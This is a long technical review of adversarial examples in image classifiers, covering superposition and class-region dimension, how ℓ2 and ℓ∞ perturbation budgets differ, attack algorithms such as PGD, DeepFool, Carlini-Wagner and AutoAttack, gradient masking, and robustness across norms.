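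Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Older results also support the second point. For example, the linear classifier that Biggio and colleagues fooled in 2013 computed a single score to separate 3s from 7s, so its representation couldn't be crowded.

### If most neurons have one main job

Interpretability researchers first used superposition to explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 question how common such mixing is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network in the best-known adversarial example by Goodfellow and colleagues. After changing the architecture, but not the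 network's size or training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

Studies of language models provide similar evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable. Owen Lewis, a coauthor of that last paper, and Gorton had argued a year earlier that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

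None of this work is about adversarial attacks, so its implications for them have to be inferred. If each neuron represents one feature, the features within that layer lie at right angles and don't interfere there, which would weaken the case for superposition as the main cause. But these studies mostly describe what neurons do on ordinary inputs, where the theory also predicts little interference, so interference could still appear on adversarial inputs. An attack could also add up responses that are each too weak to count as representing a second feature.

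Neurons also pass their outputs to layers with fewer dimensions. Each of the 12 blocks in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer has 1,536 neurons, and the neurons in every block add their outputs to the same 384 numbers. At most 384 directions can be at right angles to each other there, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap even if each neuron represents only one feature. A direct test would be to attack Cammarata's redesigned network and the original with the same perturbation budget. If the redesigned network were no more robust, mixed neurons would be an unlikely cause.

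### How large is a class?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10, this set is every point in the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible images where the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. Most of these images look nothing like the class. To sample an image from the set, they start from random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

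They measure the dimension of these samples mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio equals 3,072 when the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and 1 when they vary in only one. Two directions with variances of 1 and 0.1 give about 1.2, because the second adds little. For an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060. For photographs of a single class it was about 10, and another method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

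Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in so many directions must come close to every image. They illustrate this with a random ellipsoid of dimension d in a cube of dimension D. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 on average in each squared coordinate, which gives 512 for D = 3,072. The first term adds up the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second accounts for an ellipsoid too small to reach the point in the remaining directions. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

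The fall is large, but even a squared distance of 50 is much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 has a squared ℓ2 length of at most 3. The formula also treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it underestimates the distance an attacker must cover. With the radii from the simulation, it gives a squared distance of about 11 at full dimension instead of 50.

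The theory predicts that more robust networks have class regions of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 rose. These are the participation ratios for four of them.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | Noise |
| 60.0% | 289 for horse, 307 for dog | Recognisable for these two classes |
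| 71.1% | 80 for deer, 133 for dog, 140 for horse | Recognisable for these three classes |

The most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250 across all ten classes, still about 25 times that of photographs. The distance from random noise to the class region also rose as the dimension fell. The squared ℓ2 distance rose from near 0 for the least robust networks to about 600 for the most robust.

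### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues' sampling method makes cause and effect hard to separate. If a network is vulnerable, the search can reach any class with a tiny change to the starting noise, so the final samples are almost the same as the noise. The noise varies equally in every direction. A million samples of it, the number used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the 3,060 measured for the ordinary network. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which replaces its variation with patterns typical of the class and lowers the ratio. A high ratio is therefore partly a result of the network being easy to fool, because the search stops early.

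An experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, is consistent with this. The team sampled images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" and images that matched a string of random letters. Both sets looked like noise and had participation ratios above 135,000, so the measured dimension did not depend on whether the text meant anything. The starting point probably matters a great deal. A search against a vulnerable network that started from photographs would end at photographs with faint perturbations, and their participation ratio would be close to that of the originals.

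The word "dimension" can also mislead here. Every image that a network confidently classifies as a cat lies in a small region of images with the same label, as with the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. That region extends in all 3,072 directions, for robust and fragile networks alike. The same is true of people, who still recognise a cat after a faint change to any pixel. The participation ratio describes how evenly a set of samples is spread, and a lower ratio doesn't by itself show that the class fills less of the cube. Comparing it with the ratio for photographs also means comparing everything a network would classify as a cat with the pictures people happen to take of cats.

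The comparison of 18 networks still indicates that training a network to resist attacks near photographs also changes its behaviour far from them. Robust accuracy measures resistance to small changes near photographs, whereas the samples start from noise, far from any photograph. The team also found that, across networks, the distance to a class from photographs correlated strongly with the distance from noise. But nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to have low-dimensional class regions, so the lower dimension could be a result of robustness instead of its cause. To find out, researchers would have to reduce the dimension by some means other than adversarial training and then check whether photographs had become harder to attack.

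## What changes when a perturbation is measured in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2?

A network can withstand every attack within the usual ℓ2 limit and fail within the usual ℓ∞ limit, or the reverse, because each limit allows perturbations that the other excludes. The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A fixed conversion factor between the norms doesn't prevent this, because the right factor depends on how each classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. Attackers also have to search differently under each norm, and a poor search under either one makes a network look more robust than it is.

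### A cube and a ball

The perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of at most ε form a cube, in which each of the d entries runs from −ε to ε. Those with an ℓ2 length of at most ε form a ball. To compare the norms, let m be the size of the largest entry of a perturbation δ, so that ‖δ‖∞ = m. The squared ℓ2 length is a sum of d squares. One of them is m² and none is larger, so the sum lies between m² and d·m². Taking square roots gives

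‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The two norms are equal when only one entry changes. The ℓ2 norm is √d times the ℓ∞ norm when every entry changes by the same magnitude, which happens at the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube.

The corner of a square is 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, but in 3,072 dimensions the corner of a cube is 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. Most of the cube's volume is also far from the centre. A random point in the cube has an ℓ2 length of about √(d/3)·ε, which for ε = 8/255 is 1.0, twice the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

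The table's budgets are the ones Croce and Hein (2020) used to test most of the CIFAR-10 networks and all of the ImageNet networks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The ImageNet figures are based on an assumed image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
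| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 length of a corner of that cube | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Usual ℓ2 budget | 0.5 | 3 |
| Largest ℓ∞ cube inside that ball | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the resulting perturbation has an ℓ2 norm three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to change nine values from 0 to 1, while changing every value by the ℓ∞ limit produces a perturbation with twice the permitted ℓ2 norm.

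Robustness in one norm therefore guarantees only a little robustness in the other. If a CIFAR-10 network withstands every perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5, the inequality guarantees that it withstands ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size 2.3/255. Conversely, robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 length of 0.031. Certified radii shrink in the same way when they are converted from one norm to the other.

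Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks from the same research group, one trained for each norm. They measured 69.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 49.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The higher ℓ2 score does not show that robustness is easier to achieve in ℓ2, because both figures would change with the budgets. Under the √d rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use to match budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 used here.

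### Distance to a flat boundary

A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, by w·δ. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker can change it by at most ε‖w‖₂, because w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker reaches this maximum by using the full budget and pointing δ in the direction of w.

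Both results follow from the rule that the largest change in the score under an ℓp budget of ε is ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For a network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues apply the rule to the gradient of the loss, so a small attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖q.

The rule also gives the distance to the boundary. An attacker reaches it when the largest possible change equals the size of the current score, so the ℓp distance from x is

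|w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

Dividing the ℓ2 distance by the ℓ∞ distance gives ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all the weights are the same size. For random Gaussian weights it is about 0.8√d, or 44 on CIFAR-10.

Suppose two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images each have a weight vector with an ℓ2 length of 1. Classifier A uses one pixel value, with a weight of 1. Classifier B gives each of the 3,072 pixel values a weight of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. For one image, A's score is 0.25 and B's is 0.5.

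| Classifier | Score | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25, or 64/255 |
| B (all values equally) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009, or 2.3/255 |

B is twice as robust as A in ℓ2 but about 28 times less robust in ℓ∞. An attacker can fool only A with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 and only B with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For ImageNet images, the same construction makes B 194 times less robust than A in ℓ∞. In general, the ranking reverses when the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ increases by a larger factor from A to B than the ℓ2 distance does.

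A theorem by Prescott and colleagues also favours using few pixels. Suppose the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and a classifier must be wrong on a fixed share of them. The error set that grows least when expanded by a given ℓ∞ distance is a half-space that depends on one coordinate, whereas in ℓ2 half-spaces in all directions do equally well. But in photographs, where neighbouring pixels vary together, a classifier that adds up many related pixels can gain enough margin to make up for the larger ℓ1 norm of its weights.

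### Steps and projections

Unlike the one-step fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step. It starts at the image or at a random point within the budget and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the norm. In ℓ2 this adds α∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂ to δ, and in ℓ∞ it adds α·sign(∇ₓL).
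3. If δ now exceeds the budget, move it to the nearest permitted perturbation. In ℓ2 this means multiplying all of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. In ℓ∞ it means cutting each entry off at −ε or ε.
4. Cut off any pixel value below 0 or above 1.

The third operation, projection, changes the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0.12) from the three-pixel example differently under the two norms. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is 0.13, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.065 halves every entry and gives (0.015, −0.02, 0.06). An ℓ∞ budget of 0.065 reduces only the third entry and gives (0.03, −0.04, 0.065). The fourth operation can only move entries of δ closer to zero, so the result stays within the budget under either norm.

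The kind of step an attack takes has to match the norm that limits the perturbation. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a 100-step attack reduced a network's accuracy to 54% with sign steps, but only to 65% with ℓ2 steps under the same ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 step barely changes the input values with small gradients, so much of the change that the ℓ∞ budget allows them can go unused. Researchers still use both kinds of step, as in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which uses them to alter a single output of a model of the brain.

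### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Other attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds such an attack from the distance formula for flat boundaries. At each step, the algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to each wrong class k by dividing the gap between the correct class's score and k's score by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients, then steps to the boundary of the nearest class. It repeats this until the label changes, then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

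The step follows the difference between the gradients in ℓ2 and the signs of that difference in ℓ∞. As with classifiers A and B, the nearest class may differ between the norms.

For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool because a sign step changes every value by the same magnitude, which gives it the greatest ℓ2 length possible for its ℓ∞ size.

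Carlini and Wagner instead minimise the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target class's score. Once the target class has the highest score, the second term is zero and the search only has to shorten the perturbation. They avoided cross-entropy because its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image but 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With cross-entropy, a c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end.

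This search stalls when the ℓ∞ norm replaces the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Suppose one entry is 0.5 and another is slightly smaller. A step that reduces the first can let the second grow past it, and the next step then reduces the second and lets the first grow. Carlini and Wagner solved this by penalising every entry above a threshold τ, which they started at 1 and lowered by 10% whenever all the entries were below it.

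They ran both attacks on the same undefended networks, so their averages show roughly how the two distances relate in practice. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

| Network | Average ℓ2 length | Average ℓ∞ size | Ratio | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 0.13 | 10 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.0092 | 18 | 55 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.32 | 0.004 | 80 | 518 |

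All three ratios are well below √d, which suggests that these networks depend much more on some pixel values than on others. The ImageNet ratio is probably too low, because the attack always produced valid image files and 0.004 is the smallest change such a file can record. For the CIFAR-10 network, the usual budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ are each about three times the average distance in that norm. Relative to that distance, they allow an attacker about equally large changes, although by the √d rule the ℓ∞ budget is three and a half times as large as the ℓ2 budget.

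### What the perturbations look like

A single ℓ∞ step changes every value with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, up or down, so a blank sky can change as much as the object in front of it. An ℓ2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so most of the change goes to the pixels that affect the answer most. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 brightness levels if it is spread evenly over the whole image, or by about 7 levels if it is spread over only a tenth of the values.

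People can rarely see the smallest perturbations that fool a network, whether they are measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner judged none of their displayed CIFAR-10 images distinguishable from the originals in either norm. On MNIST, a few of the ℓ∞ changes were visible, but almost none of the ℓ2 changes were. The most visible change in both norms was to a 7 that the network then classified as a 6. They also altered completely black and completely white images so that the network classified them as each of the ten digits, but a person could not recognise any of the digits.

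Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, tried to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. The loss gradient was much larger at images from ℓ2 attacks than at ordinary images, because the ℓ2 examples lay close to the decision boundary. Images from ℓ∞ attacks showed no such difference, but a detector that worked directly on the pixels could identify them. The norm may not be the main reason for this contrast, because the ℓ2 attacks included DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, which stop near the boundary, whereas attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and PGD use a fixed perturbation budget and can go well past the boundary.

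### Gradients that hide a weakness

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are zero or misleading and give the search no useful direction. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the input, but the attack misses them, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

A common cause is a very confident network. If z_i is the score of class i and p_i its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

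(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over other classes i of p_i∇z_i.

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. Both kinds of PGD step discard the gradient's size, so a small gradient is harmless unless the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so its true robustness stays the same in every norm. But a lead of 0.2 over the nearest other class becomes a lead of 200, and that class's probability drops to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient then becomes zero. Its sign is also zero, and it has no direction for the ℓ2 step to follow, so both attacks stay where they started.

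Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, its robust accuracy was 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack but 40.2% under a stronger set of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective. On another defence, robust accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under an attack with a different loss.

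*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that zero gradients still occur in classifiers trained on voting data. Some of these classifiers gave one answer a probability of exactly 1. For one network, the attack did not become steadily more successful as the budget grew. This is a warning sign in any norm, since a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

Gradients can also be large but misleading. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the network's behaviour a short distance away. The defence's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Croce and Hein's two gradient attacks on the loss reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and a random search that used no gradients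 reduced it to 20.4%. When random search reduces accuracy this much further than gradient attacks do, gradient masking is the likely reason.

Some defences that look suspicious hold up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests networks that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression method lost its apparent robustness once the attacks worked around its masked gradients. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, kept most of its accuracy, and the attacks that used its true gradient were the strongest or close to it. But at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, which suggests some masking at large budgets.

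### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning the attack by hand. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. It halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point found so far.
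- **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the gap between two scores by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest successful perturbation, using a linear approximation of the boundary as DeepFool does.
- **Square Attack** is the random search. It makes up to 5,000 queries to the network and needs no gradient.

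Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, with the same settings in both norms, on 49 published deterministic networks and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The largest drop was 64 points among the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ and 7 points among the six trained for ℓ2, but six networks are too few to show that gradient masking is rarer in ℓ2.

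AutoAttack remains a popular test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it with the same four components. Running it for longer may add little. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, doubling the iterations of every attack except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02%. But a defence can still cause all four attacks to miss adversarial examples.

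### The same networks under both norms

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, many of them on the same networks in both norms. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

They scored each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches this perturbation, and 0% if it finds nothing even at the budget where the combined attacks fool the network on every image. The table gives scores for three CIFAR-10 networks. The first has a certified defence, the second is adversarially trained, and the third uses k-winners-take-all.

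| Attack | Certified, ℓ2 | Certified, ℓ∞ | Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | k-winners, ℓ2 | k-winners, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 78.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| PGD | 60.6% | 93.4% | 87.3% | 96.5% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| One gradient step | 45.6% | 84.1% | 25.6% | 62.1% | 38.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepFool | 57.6% | 79.5% | 27.1% | 27.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
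| FAB | 86.1% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Each score measures how far an attack falls short of the best attack known in the same norm, so the scores can't show in which norm a network is more robust. The one-step attack falls much further short in ℓ2, so on these networks it would overstate robustness more in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. This may be because the ℓ∞ step needs only the sign of each gradient entry to be right, while the ℓ2 step also depends on the entries' relative sizes.

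An attack's implementation and loss function can affect its results more than the choice of norm. On ImageNet, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the first used cross-entropy, while the second used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's output scores.

The last two columns show gradient masking in both norms on one network. DeepFool and FAB fooled the network on more than 90% of images when the perturbation could be any size, but their perturbations were so large that both attacks scored about 1%. Both use the gradient to calculate the distance to the boundary, which may be why they did much worse than PGD, which uses only the gradient's direction. Even Auto-PGD's scores of 94% to 95% may be too high, because every attack in the comparison uses gradients. The reference therefore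 leaves out random search, which was the most effective single attack on this defence in Croce and Hein's test.

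## Does training against one norm protect against the other?

Training against one norm gives partial protection against the other. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 59.7% of images correctly under ℓ2 attack, compared with 68.7% for a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. The gap was larger under ℓ∞ attack, where the ℓ2-trained network scored 27.3% and the ℓ∞-trained network scored 48.1%. A single network trained against several norms at once can come within three points of the ℓ2-trained network under ℓ2 attack and of the ℓ∞-trained network under ℓ∞ attack.

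### Cross-tests

Those figures are for a small residual network, ResNet-18. Croce and Hein also attacked larger networks that other groups had trained. They used two versions of Auto-PGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack. The budgets were 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2 for ImageNet.

| Network | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
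|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S (a transformer) | ℓ∞ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% |

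Training against either norm improves robustness in both. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 0% robust accuracy in both norms, while networks trained against either norm score above 0% in both. The protection in the other norm also extends well beyond the small radius that geometry guarantees.

On ImageNet, the two ResNet-50s show the opposite pattern from the CIFAR-10 networks. The ℓ2-trained one is only 5 points behind in ℓ∞, while the ℓ∞-trained one is 23 points behind in ℓ2. The budgets may explain part of this, because the ℓ2 network was trained with a budget of 3 but tested with a budget of 2. After scaling by √d, a budget of 3 is also larger relative to the ℓ∞ budget than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is on CIFAR-10. The architecture also matters, because the ℓ∞-trained transformer did better in ℓ2 than the ℓ2-trained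 ResNet-50.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that on MNIST, training against one norm gave almost no protection against the other. They ran several attacks in each norm, with perturbations of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞-trained network was 91.1% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but 11.3% accurate under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained network was 71.8% accurate under ℓ2 attacks but 0.4% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks.

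PGD alone would have hidden the first of these failures. It left the ℓ∞-trained network with 78.1% accuracy in ℓ2, while an attack that uses only the network's predictions reduced accuracy to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this gradient masking to the first layer, where the filters with large weights respond only to pixel values above 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't activate these filters. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can raise about 44 pixels to 0.3, or fewer pixels well above that. But the filters' gradients are zero at the original image, so PGD can't use them to find which pixels to raise.

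A network trained against one norm can be quickly retrained against the other, but it loses some robustness to the first. Croce and Hein took the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet in the table and trained it against ℓ2 attacks for three more passes through the data. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 80.0%, close to the 81.7% of the network trained only against ℓ2 attacks, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 47.4%. Retraining the ℓ2-trained network against ℓ∞ attacks raised its ℓ∞ accuracy from 43.1% to 58.5% and lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 81.7% to 73.5%.

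### The best scores in each norm

RobustBench lists these networks first. It has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, February 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | *MIMIR*, December 2023 |

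These records are old for a fast-moving field. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. In July, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) analysed 186 robust networks from the leaderboard, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. Bunzel names a different ℓ∞ leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28%. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second, with 73.10%. Its lower figure may come from a stronger attack, because RobustBench accepts outside evaluations that lower a network's score below its AutoAttack result.

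In the 2023 paper that reports the record ℓ2 result, the same architecture scored 70.69% when trained for ℓ∞. The 14-point gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores is partly due to the choice of perturbation budgets.

The loss of clean accuracy also differs between the norms. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points for 41 ℓ∞ networks and 4.0 points for nine ℓ2 networks. Bunzel attributes the smaller ℓ2 loss to the weaker ℓ2 budget. Among the ten most robust networks in each norm, average clean accuracy is almost the same, at 93.65% for ℓ∞ and 93.80% for ℓ2. But the ℓ∞ networks are the best of 98 and the ℓ2 networks the best of 20, so the ℓ∞ group was selected more strictly.

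### What the training norm does to a linear classifier

Linear classifiers show why the two kinds of training produce different results. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. The worst attack within a budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

- L(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁) for ℓ∞ attacks
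- L(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₂) for ℓ2 attacks

where L is a loss that falls as the margin grows. ℓ∞ training thus acts like a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and ℓ2 training like a penalty on their ℓ2 norm. The match is not exact, because the penalty sits inside the loss and has little effect on examples with a large margin.

The ℓ1 norm adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, so a weight whose benefit is smaller than its penalty is best set to zero. The ℓ2 norm adds almost no penalty for a tiny weight if other weights are already large. ℓ∞ training therefore favours a few large weights, while ℓ2 training keeps many small ones.

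Suppose an input has 3,072 entries. The first has a mean of y, the other 3,071 have a mean of only 0.02y, and every entry has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data, the best weights against ℓ2 attacks are proportional to these means, whatever the attack budget. The best weights against ℓ∞ attacks are proportional to the means after each is moved towards zero by the budget ε, with any mean smaller than ε set to zero. At ε = 8/255, or 0.031, only the first entry has a nonzero weight.

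| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries (best for ℓ2) | 99.9% | 64% | 98% |
| First entry only (best for ℓ∞) | 97.7% | 97% | 84% |

The conflict arises because the signal is uneven across entries. If every entry had a mean of 0.05y, both kinds of training would weight all entries equally.

With limited data, the penalty also affects how well the classifier learns. An ℓ1 penalty helps when only a few entries carry the signal, because it removes weights that fit noise. When the signal is spread over many entries, an ℓ1 penalty discards useful ones, so an ℓ2 penalty works better. Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) and Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analyse this dependence for linear classifiers, but deep networks may not follow the same rule.

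### When robustness to both is impossible

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some pairs of attacks, no classifier can resist both. They used the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, and each weak feature has mean ηy.

As before, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can give the weak features the other class's distribution. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters inputs from class +1 and the ℓ1 attacker alters inputs from class −1. In both sets of altered inputs, the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak features look like class −1. The two sets have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. The same holds with the classes swapped,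 so accuracy under the two attacks adds up to exactly 100%. The average is therefore 50%, which a classifier would also get by giving the same answer every time.

The theorem concerns ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Tramèr and Boneh extend it to other pairs of dual norms, ℓp and ℓq with p below 2. This excludes ℓ2, which is its own dual. They also prove a nearly identical limit for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they cite Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who had earlier shown a trade-off for data on two concentric spheres.

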